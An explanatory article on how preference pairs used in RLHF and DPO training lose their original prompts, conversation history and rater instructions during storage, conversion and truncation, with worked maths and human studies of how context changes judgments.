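# Preference judgments separated from their original context and reconstructed afterwards

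## What does a preference record contain, and what can go missing from it?

Preference data are records of comparative judgments about text. A person, or now often another language model, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments and use them to shape how a language model answers. The best-known way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

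For each judgment, the rater read a particular prompt, perhaps after several turns of conversation, and had written guidance about what to prefer. Stored records keep only some of this context, and people who reuse the records sometimes try to reconstruct the rest.

### One record, taken apart

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes a record whose prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay, in "1 3 1 format", about why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A discusses vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Response B discusses sales, market reach and supply chains. A is better under a criterion that favours verified nutritional facts and historical data, while B is better under one that favours attention to the economic impact on the food industry. Each criterion comes with a situation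 that would explain it. In the first, a student has a project for a nutrition class, and in the second, a student is preparing for a business competition.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote this record, and every pair was designed to have two criteria, one favouring each side, so it isn't typical of everyday rating. But the reversals make sense to people. In a blind check of 100 pairs with criteria, human judges agreed with the intended choice 97% of the time.

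Suppose the user mentioned the nutrition class in an earlier message, and the rater had the nutrition criterion on screen and chose A.

As printed, each response is a single paragraph announcing what "this essay" will cover, so both miss the five-paragraph format. A reader needs the prompt to see that A won despite sharing this fault with B. Without it, they can't tell that the user asked for a format, or whether the user wanted advocacy or a neutral overview. The prompt also set much of the standard for choosing between the responses. As Lambert points out, a chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

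If the earlier turns are also removed, the nutrition class disappears, and nothing about the user favours vitamins over supply chains. In real conversations, a comparison can depend even more on earlier turns. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an interface in which a worker chats with a model, picks one of two responses at each step, and continues from the one picked. A conversation typically yields about four comparisons, so the later pairs follow a transcript that the worker's earlier choices helped to produce.

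At this point, the rater's instruction still explains the choice. Without it, the mark on A could reflect the nutrition, the history, the prose style or a random choice, and it is no longer clear whether the mark means A was better or worse. In the data of Bai and colleagues, workers on the helpfulness task had to choose the more helpful and honest response, while workers on the "red-teaming" task, who tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, had to choose the more *harmful* one. The two interfaces looked almost the same. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, so anyone who pooled the raw clicks and read them all as approval would have nearly half of them backwards. Outsiders seldom get the full instructions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect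 it.

Smaller influences on a choice include the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, which may have called for brevity or a certain tone. The choice also depends on who the rater is. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Raters in that project could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the remaining labels didn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

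A *preference pair* is two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Its *context* is everything else that was relevant to the choice: the prompt, the conversation history, the system prompt, the *rater instructions* (the written criteria for what to prefer) and the identity of the judge. A *detached pair* is a preference pair that someone stores or uses without part of that context, whether because of truncation, a format conversion or a faulty join.

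Even an intact record is ambiguous about the rater's preferences, and losing context makes the ambiguity worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a rater who is given two answers to a medical question and picks the cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater cared about caution, how much about concision, or what the same rater would do with two longer answers.

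### How a record becomes a training signal

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has an unseen score and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

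Here $x$ is the prompt, which in practice means all the text the training program places before the response, including earlier turns. The two responses are $y_1$ and $y_2$, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and a gap of zero between the two scores gives one half.

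A *reward model* estimates these scores. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response read together. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the following loss small:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The chosen response is $y_c$, the rejected one is $y_r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all records. Suppose the model scores pizza response A at 2 and response B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the rater did choose A, the loss on that record is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater applied the economic criterion and chose B, the same scores give a loss of about 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's instead of lowering it. Both records have the same $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The standard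 record contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, so it omits the criterion the rater used.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses the same triples but trains the language model on them without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

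The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model before preference training. Their ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is above one when training has made the response more likely. The positive number $\beta$ comes from a penalty on drifting from the reference model.

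Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model and −46 under the model in training, a rise of 4. The rejected response's log-probability goes from −48 to −54, a fall of 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$, so the predicted probability is again 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The scaled log-ratio replaces the reward model's score, which is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

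The equivalence has a derivation behind it. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

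$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

### What the comparisons leave open

The same cancellation works for any function of the prompt. Take a reward $r$, pick any function $f$, and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

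$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ fit any set of preference data equally well. Zhao states this as a proposition about "prompt shifts". Rafailov and colleagues also prove it, and add that the two rewards lead to the same optimal model because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ cancels between the numerator and $Z(x)$.

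Preference data determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Scores of 102 and 101 for two responses to a prompt about pizza fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. If a reward model gives 102 to a pizza essay and 3 to some tax advice, the comparisons it learned from provide no reason to call the essay better. A large difference between two responses to the same prompt also doesn't show that either is good, since both could be terrible.

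It would be easy to conclude that the prompt is dispensable, since its contribution cancels. That does not follow. One can split a reward into three parts,

$$r(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x,y)$$

where $f$ depends on the prompt, $g$ on the response, and $h$ on how well this response suits this prompt. (The split needs some convention to be unique, such as making $h$ average out to zero.) Subtraction removes $f$ and leaves both $g$ and $h$. The part $g$ is the *prompt-free reward*: credit for clean prose, say, whatever the question was. A model that never sees the prompt can learn $g$ at best.

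The harm from losing part of a preference record depends on how much the choice relied on that part. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to hold under all conceivable circumstances. A basic preference would still hold without its context, but the preference for pizza response A would not. The measurements are consistent with this, though they removed the rater's criterion and kept the prompt. Nine models given the pizza dataset's prompts and responses without the criteria picked the intended response 49% to 52% of the time, a near-chance result that the dataset's design guarantees. With the criteria added, the eight models not trained on this dataset reached 68% to 93%. On Preference Bench, another synthetic dataset with written criteria, the same nine models scored 80% to 95% without the criteria, and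 adding them barely helped.

### Deleted, swapped and inferred

If the prompt is missing, anyone who uses the pair must put something in place of $x$, even if only a blank.

A *deleted prompt* is removed and not replaced, so the training program scores the vitamin paragraph against the supply-chain paragraph with no request before either. The record has lost information but is still true, because someone did prefer A to B for some purpose. The model can learn a general preference for responses like A from it. Deletion is also easy to detect, since a script can count empty fields.

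A *swapped prompt* belongs to another record. If the pizza pair is attached to a question about contesting a parking fine, the triple implies that a rater found vitamin C a better answer to that question than supply chains, a judgment nobody made. Every field still looks valid, and both loss functions can be computed as usual because neither depends on whether $x$ is the text the rater saw. If prompts are swapped at random across the whole dataset, they have no statistical relation to the choices, and a model with enough data should learn to ignore them, which is roughly the result of deleting them. A partly swapped dataset trains the model inconsistently, because the intact records train it to use the prompt while the swapped ones train it not to.

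*Inferred context* is a guess made afterwards from the responses, the label or both, usually by a language model. For the pizza pair, a reasonable guess might be "Write an introduction to an essay on the nutrition and history of Hawaiian pizza." This is on topic and plausible, which a swapped prompt rarely is, but it omits the five-paragraph format and favours the response that won.

Pitis and colleagues give a bound that shows where a wrong guess does its damage. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between the two responses under the true context $c$. Let $\hat\Delta_c$ be a model's estimate of the gap when it has the true context, and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ its estimate when it has the guessed context $\hat c$. Then

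$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The term $|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|$ is the model's error with the right context, and $|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$ is how far the wrong guess shifts its estimate. If the true gap under the nutrition criterion is 2 in favour of A, and the model estimates 1.5 under that criterion but −1.5 under the economic one, then guessing the economic criterion produces an error of 3.5, of which 3 comes from the guess.

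Pitis and colleagues also consider the extreme case in which the context states which response is preferred. Prediction is then perfect, and the only difficulty left is inferring the context. Someone who infers the context after seeing the label can drift towards this case without noticing. The better the inferred context seems to explain the choice, the weaker its fit is as evidence of what the rater read.

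## How do preference pairs lose their context in practice?

Preference pairs mostly lose their context through ordinary data handling. Companies publish fewer fields than their raters saw, people convert the files to other formats, and training libraries truncate text that is too long. HH-RLHF, the crowdworker comparisons Anthropic released from Bai and colleagues' project, is a useful example because so many people have converted it.

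### From the rating screen to the file

An HH-RLHF worker saw a conversation and two candidate replies, followed written instructions, and used a scale to rate the strength of their preference. The released record has only two text fields, "chosen" and "rejected", each containing the entire conversation with one of the replies at the end. It has no separate prompt field and no information about the worker, the instructions or the strength of the preference. The project used two sets of instructions, and only a folder name, such as "helpful-base", shows which set a worker followed.

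Converting a dataset can easily drop its folder names. A conversion script from Hugging Face (2024) loads only the helpful-base folder of HH-RLHF. The code that Rafailov and colleagues released with DPO loads the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together and groups them by prompt. For each prompt, it stores a list of responses, a list of pairs and one response for initial fine-tuning, but not the folder each pair came from.

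Most preference data formats have no field for the criterion used to choose between responses. PyTorch's guide to preference data for torchtune, its fine-tuning library, says that an annotator prefers one response "according to some pre-set criterion", but the format doesn't record that criterion. System prompts can also be lost. Torchtune's HH-RLHF loader has an option that adds a new system message to every record, overriding any existing one, so the model trains on an instruction that no rater saw.

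### Splitting the HH-RLHF transcripts

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of the response alone, so training requires separating the prompt from the response. With HH-RLHF, someone has to use the two transcripts to work out where the prompt ends.

The DPO code finds the last label that opens an assistant turn in the chosen transcript and takes everything up to and including that label as the prompt. It then removes the same number of characters from the start of the rejected transcript. This works when the two transcripts match up to that point, but the code doesn't check that they do. If the chosen reply includes a sample dialogue with the same label, the last label falls inside the reply. Part of the chosen reply then moves into the prompt, and the rejected reply loses as many characters from its start, perhaps all of them. The code raises no error, because it only checks that the label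 occurs somewhere.

Another approach is to compare the transcripts and treat whatever they share as the prompt. TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, has a function for this. Its *Data Utilities* page defines the prompt as the longest run of conversation turns that the two transcripts have in common. In the page's example, both conversations start with "What color is the sky?" and the replies are "It is blue." and "It is green." The question becomes the prompt, and both replies stay whole.

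That depends on the data being divided into turns. HH-RLHF stores each transcript as one long string, and in a string the units are characters. Zare Chavoshi (2025), in *Source code for easydel.trainers.prompt_utils*, adapts the TRL function for another training library, EasyDeL, and the same loop runs over turns or characters depending on what it receives. If the rejected reply is "It is black." instead of "It is green.", the two strings agree for two letters of the last word:

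| Rule | Recovered prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at the last assistant label | the question | It is blue. | It is black. |
| Longest shared run of characters | the question, then "It is bl" | ue. | ack. |
| Shared characters, then back to the last assistant label | the question | It is blue. | It is black. |
| Longest shared run of whole turns | the question | It is blue. | It is black. |

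Hugging Face's HH-RLHF script uses the rule in the third row. According to a comment in the code, the replies may share a common start. The script also handles the sample dialogue correctly because it ignores any label after the first difference. But if two transcripts differ in an earlier turn, it splits them at that turn, so each "response" contains the rest of its conversation, including the user's messages.

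How much does a cut in the middle of a word matter? Less than it looks, at least for DPO. Let $s$ be the shared opening, $u$ and $v$ the remainders of the chosen and rejected replies, and $xs$ the prompt with $s$ added to its end. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces, so

$$\log\rho_\theta(x,su) - \log\rho_\theta(x,sv) = \big[\log\rho_\theta(x,s) + \log\rho_\theta(xs,u)\big] - \big[\log\rho_\theta(x,s) + \log\rho_\theta(xs,v)\big]$$

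and the two $\log\rho_\theta(x,s)$ terms cancel. The DPO loss is the same wherever the cut falls within the shared text. One exception comes from tokenization, which divides text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that a model reads. A model may read "black" as a single token but "bl" and "ack" as two, and then the probabilities do change. A reward model reads the prompt and response joined together, so it doesn't need the boundary at all. In Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the recommendation is accordingly an explicit prompt for DPO and an implicit one, left inside both texts, for reward models.

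Splitting the prompt from the response in the middle of a word does more harm when someone reuses the two parts separately. A developer who extracts the prompts to generate new answers would make the model continue from "It is bl". Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would train the model to answer with "ue."

The problem is more serious for pairs that have lost their prompt altogether. The EasyDeL function treats a missing prompt field as a sign that both texts contain the prompt, so it uses their shared opening. If someone saved two pizza essays without the request, and both opened with "This essay will explain", those four words would become the prompt, and a script that counts empty prompt fields would no longer find the deletion. If the essays have no opening in common, the prompt is normally blank, unless the chosen text ends with a space. The function checks whether the character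 before the first difference is a space, and when the texts differ from the very first character, Python checks the last character of the chosen text instead. The whole chosen response except its final space then becomes the prompt, and the pair compares a space with the last character of the rejected response.

Small errors can also add information that the rater never had. In the posted copy of Hugging Face's script, the chosen reply's role is misspelled as "assitant", while the rejected reply's role is spelled correctly. If a later program formats messages by role, the model could receive the chosen and rejected replies in different formats for a reason unrelated to their content.

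### Records that are too long

Training programs limit the length of a record and shorten longer ones by cutting either the start, which removes context, or the end, which removes part of the response. TRL's default limit is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and response together. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from before version 0.29, the default was to keep the end of an over-long sequence, which removes the system prompt and the earliest turns first. Hugging Face's newer *DPO Trainer* page lists keeping the start as the default and the old option as deprecated.

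If a 900-token conversation has a chosen reply of 400 tokens and a rejected reply of 200, the two sequences have 1,300 and 1,100 tokens. Under the old default, the chosen sequence loses the first 276 tokens of the conversation and the rejected sequence the first 76. The model therefore scores the replies after two different prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel, and the loss omits their difference, $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$. The longer reply loses more of the conversation, so the error is related to length.

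The new default keeps all 900 tokens of the conversation but only the first 124 tokens of each reply. If the rater chose a reply for its conclusion, the model is now trained on its opening instead. If the conversation is 1,100 tokens long, nothing remains of either reply. The predicted probability is then one half whatever the model does, so it learns nothing from the record.

HH-RLHF transcripts run to about 1,500 tokens, counted with the T5 language model's tokenizer, so the limit affects only the longer ones. It affects Reddit data more. Stanford's card for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues made from Reddit posts, gives lengths of up to 10,100 tokens. Because training didn't converge on inputs over 512 tokens, the card advises users to shorten only the question, by truncating the post "as much as possible" and leaving the comments intact,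 and to skip any record that still doesn't fit.

### Votes in place of a comparison

SHP contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each record has a post with a question or instruction, two comments that reply directly to it, and a label for the preferred comment. The label comes from the comments' Reddit scores, which start at 1, rise with each upvote and fall with each downvote, so nobody had to read the two comments side by side.

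A higher score alone is poor evidence of preference, because early comments have more time to collect votes. Stanford counts a comment as preferred if it has the higher score even though it was written later. Both comments need a score of at least 2, and the post needs a score of at least 10. The post must be unedited text from before 2023, and comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked are excluded.

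Suppose one comment is posted at nine in the morning and ends with a score of 2, and another is posted at noon and ends with 3. The pair meets the rules for time and score. As few as three votes could have produced these scores, and they could have come from three different people, none of whom read both comments. The voters also had no common instructions, so one may have rewarded accuracy and another a joke.

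The time rule has an empirical origin. In *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a thread on the dataset's page, Ethayarajh explained that the team first took the higher score as the preference whatever the order of posting. They measured how much the text helped a model to predict the label:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that models of type $\mathcal V$ can reach without the text $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest they can reach with it. The difference was zero for the unfiltered data, so these models could not learn to predict the labels from the text. In all the easiest pairs to learn, the higher-scoring comment was written second, and the team kept only pairs in that order. After filtering, a FLAN-T5 model with about 3 billion parameters predicted 72% to 73% of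 the labels correctly.

This is good evidence that the filter removed noise, but weaker evidence that the remaining labels measure helpfulness, since a model can also learn to predict which comments amuse a forum. A later writer may also have read the earlier comment and improved on it. When rayhou (2023), in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, asked whether Reddit's ranking distorts the scores, the maintainers agreed that visible high scores attract further votes, an effect as large as 25% to 32% in an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. They argued that the direction of the preference is still valid because the later comment must have overcome the earlier one's advantage at some point. That is plausible when the gap in scores is large, but less so for scores of 3 and 2, where the preference depends on a single vote. The maintainers themselves recommend training on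 pairs where one score is more than double the other.

SHP keeps the post, the forum, both scores and both posting times, so users can apply stricter rules. The forum matters in particular because, according to Stanford's dataset card, a model trained on cooking preferences will do badly on car repair. This could reflect the change of topic as much as a difference in what the two communities value.

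A stored post leaves out some of what the voters saw. The card's sample record is a question about taking raspberries apart into individual seeds, with a link to a picture. In one of the two comments, a user writes about juice stains and hopes that "she" gets nice photos of her dress. The stored question doesn't mention a woman or a dress. The picture or another comment might explain them, but the record contains neither.

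The documentation also contains errors. The card's numbered rules require the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other, the reverse of the rule in its introduction and in Ethayarajh's account. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the numbered rule would select the pairs that the filter was meant to exclude. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) states the time rule correctly but describes 385,000 posts with one pair each. The collection method allowed at most 7,500 posts per forum, or 135,000 in all, so many pairs must share a post. They often share a comment as well, so they are far from independent judgments.

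### Conversion and merging

Each conversion of a dataset keeps only the columns that the next program needs. In Hugging Face's DPO documentation, an example using a dataset of code preferences copies the "input" column into the prompt, keeps the two responses, and removes the "instruction" and "ID" columns, which DPO training doesn't need. Without the ID, nobody can look up the original record to see what the instruction column contained.

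UltraFeedback is a dataset whose raw records contain a language model's separate ratings of answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Hugging Face's example script extracts the results for one model and one quality and saves them under a name ending in "gpt-3.5-turbo-helpfulness". The criterion is now in the dataset's name, as with the HH-RLHF folders, so someone who merges several such datasets and keeps only the standard columns will lose it.

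Programs also differ in which fields should hold the conversation. Oumi, another open-source training library, has a DPO loader that keeps the prompt field and takes only the last assistant turn from each of the two conversations. This is correct if the prompt field contains the full history, but if it contains only the user's opening question, every turn between that question and the final reply is lost. *DPO training data format*, a forum thread, describes conflicting advice on whether the two response columns should hold the whole conversation or just the latest reply.

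Another conversion splits each pair into two separate records, labelling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Each record keeps the prompt but not the other response, so a rater who picked the better of two bad answers now appears to have approved of it. Hugging Face warns about this and suggests checking each response's absolute quality first, for instance with a reward model, which would replace part of the human judgment with a model's estimate.

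Merged datasets combine pairs with all these histories. Stanford's team trained its SteamSHP preference models on SHP and the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF, and the DPO code can load the same two sources. In the merged data, a crowdworker's direct choice and a difference between two Reddit scores look the same. Conversions also build on earlier ones. By default, PyTorch's HH-RLHF loader downloads a standardized copy by RLHFlow, a project that publishes open preference data and training recipes, so its users get transcripts split RLHFlow's way.

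Some mixtures keep a source label. For example, a user in *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification* quotes a record from the merged dataset orpo-dpo-mix-40k whose source field is "ultrachat". UltraChat is a collection of machine-generated conversations without preference labels, so the field shows where the question came from but not who judged the answers or by what standard.

### What audits have counted

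*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited licences and attribution in more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted over 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. Since these are basic facts that could have been looked up, less obvious details are unlikely to fare better. But the audit did not measure how often preference pairs lose their context, which can happen even when licensing information is intact. HH-RLHF keeps its licence even if a script splits the transcripts incorrectly, and SHP's card discusses Reddit's terms at length although its records can't identify any voters.

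*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2025) examined HH-RLHF through manual and automated evaluation of its content and experiments on how it affects models. An audit like this can find poor or harmful text in the transcripts, but measuring lost context would require sampling converted records, finding the originals, and counting how many still have the same prompt, history and instructions. This is impossible for much of the data, either because the conversion removed the IDs or because nobody published the original instructions.

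Most of the remedies take little work. A record could have an ID that every conversion must preserve, and an explicit prompt field with the system prompt and all earlier turns as the rater saw them. It could also include the version of the rater instructions, the source dataset, and whether the label came from a direct comparison, votes or a model's ratings. A code number for each rater would link judgments by the same person without revealing who that person is. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 goes further in one respect by storing a written reason with each annotator's score, which preserves some of the standard the annotator applied, even for readers who never see the instructions.

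A record with a swapped prompt can still have every field filled in, so checking for missing fields isn't enough to detect the swap. A checksum, a short code computed from the prompt and both responses at the time of rating, would no longer match if a different prompt replaced the original.

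## How much does a human choice depend on the context in which it was made?

Researchers can test how much a choice relied on part of its context by showing people the same two responses with and without that part. Few have tried this with responses from language models. Researchers in older fields have varied the context people see when judging translations, dialogue, offensive comments and search results, but they mostly asked people to rate a single text instead of choosing between two.

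### The same responses with more context

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, ran the closest experiment. They studied queries that leave out something a good answer depends on, such as whether the user asking "Is coffee good for you?" has high blood pressure. From 3,580 queries in five datasets used to test language models, they kept the 1,881 that three models all classified as needing more context.

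The researchers didn't know the real users' situations, so they had language models invent them. For each query, the models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions, such as whether the user has hypertension, each with a set of possible answers. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question. People who checked a sample of 154 queries found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

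Three pairs of language models then answered the queries. In the standard setting, neither the models nor the judges saw any context. In the second, the judges saw the context but the answers stayed the same. In the third, the models also saw the context and wrote new answers to fit it. Because the third setting changes the answers too, only the second isolates the effect of context on judgment.

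In each setting, three people judged each of 100 queries per model pair, for 2,700 ratings in all. Five language models also judged each pair. The table gives the percentage of queries each model won by majority vote, and ties make up the rest.

| Model pair | Judges | No context | Context, same answers | Context, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | people | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
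| | models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | people | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| | models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | people | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| | models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

When the answers stayed the same, seeing the context did not change which model people preferred in any of the three pairs. Claude changed most, losing 13 points, mostly because ties rose from 4% to 18%. The human rankings reversed for two pairs, but only when the models also wrote new answers. Context affected the automated judges' rankings much more. Even with unchanged answers, it reversed their ranking for two pairs and turned a near tie into a clear win for Llama in the third.

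Agreement between judges shows a similar difference. Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judges who sided with the majority, so three people who split two to one count as 67%. When the answers were unchanged, context raised human agreement from 71% to 75%, 66% to 71%, and 71% to 74% for the three model pairs. None of these gains was statistically significant, though with 100 queries per pair the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Agreement between automated judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and every gain was significant. This matters because language models now supply many of the labels in preference data.

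The gains in human agreement may not come from the context alone. People who saw the context had to check whether each answer satisfied each follow-up question and answer before giving an overall preference. Sharing a checklist could by itself increase agreement. The checklist may also help explain why judges who saw context gave fewer reasons about style, length or tone (5 to 7 points fewer) and more about relevance and correctness.

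Steady win rates can still hide changes in individual labels. If ten pairs switch towards GPT-4o and ten towards Gemini, the totals stay the same but twenty records have the opposite label. The experiment also kept the query on screen throughout, so it measures the effect of losing information about the user's situation, but not the effect of losing the prompt.

### Translation and dialogue

Context can also reveal faults that a rater could not otherwise see. Based on judgments of single sentences, one team had reported that a machine translation of Chinese news articles into English was as good as a human one. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators choose between the two translations, judging either isolated sentences or whole articles.

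Four translators compared human and machine translations with the Chinese source. On isolated sentences, they preferred the machine translation 103 times and the human translation 86 times, a difference that was not significant. On whole articles, they preferred the human translation 104 times and the machine translation 74 times, a significant difference. Four other translators saw only the English and judged its fluency. They preferred the human translation for both sentences (106 to 66) and articles (99 to 44).

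One article was about an app whose name the human translator always gave as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated it in three different ways, including "Twitter Move Car". Someone who read only one sentence could not notice the inconsistency.

However, seeing an article gave the translators more of the translation they were judging as well as background information. The closest equivalent in preference data is a response that a training program has cut short.

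In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied the context of a dialogue response while keeping the response itself fixed. They took one response from each of 40 conversations about film recommendations, and three crowdworkers labelled it with none, some or all of the earlier conversation. For relevance, which had two possible labels, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.53 with no history to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Workers without the history called more responses relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for marking them irrelevant.

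The relevance labels given without any history matched those given with all of it for only 61% of responses. Some mismatch would occur even if history had no effect. Suppose each worker has a 70% chance of calling a response relevant, with or without the history. The majority of three workers then labels it relevant with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$, and two such majorities match $0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 66\%$ of the time. But workers who saw the same amount of history agreed more than this example assumes, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch.

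Usefulness labels changed even more. Labels given without the history matched those given with the full history for only 15% of responses. Labels spread evenly at random across the three levels would match a third of the time, so the history must have shifted the ratings systematically. Workers also agreed less with each other when they saw the full history (0.56) than when they saw none (0.64) or part of it (0.68). The full history gave them more to disagree about because it sometimes conflicted with the user's next message, which workers rating usefulness also saw. For instance, some users said they would watch a film they had already seen.

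Siro and colleagues also tried replacing the history with something shorter. When workers saw only the user's first request, extracted by a simple search for phrases like "looking for", kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the whole conversation. With a summary by GPT-4 it was 0.60 and 0.63, and with GPT-4's own description of what the user wanted it was 0.51 and 0.53, slightly worse than with no history. Workers therefore agreed more when they saw the user's own words than when they saw a paraphrase, even though GPT-4 had read the real conversation, which someone who has only a detached pair can't do. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because workers who all see the same request may agree on a label that the rest of the conversation would show to be wrong.

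### Toxicity labels

Studies of offensive comments give the best counts of how many labels change. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments that had each already been rated in isolation by ten annotators, and had five new annotators rate each one with the preceding comment visible. 94.7% of the comments kept their label as toxic or not toxic. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. Their example "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until one learns that the previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

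Context changed the labels more for tweets. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had the same pool of crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier tweets in the thread and once without. The workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive fell from 0.77 without the thread to 0.39 with it. Workers who couldn't see whether two people were joking relied on the words in the tweet, much as a model that doesn't see the prompt can only learn a prompt-free reward.

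Some labels changed for reasons other than context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined the 1,070 tweets in this dataset whose majority label had changed. One of the researchers reread them all and concluded that the context was needed in 55% of cases, that the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds in 31%, and that the tweet was unclear either way in 14%. If this is right, context changed the majority label of about 7% of all the tweets in the dataset, although another reader might have sorted the 1,070 differently.

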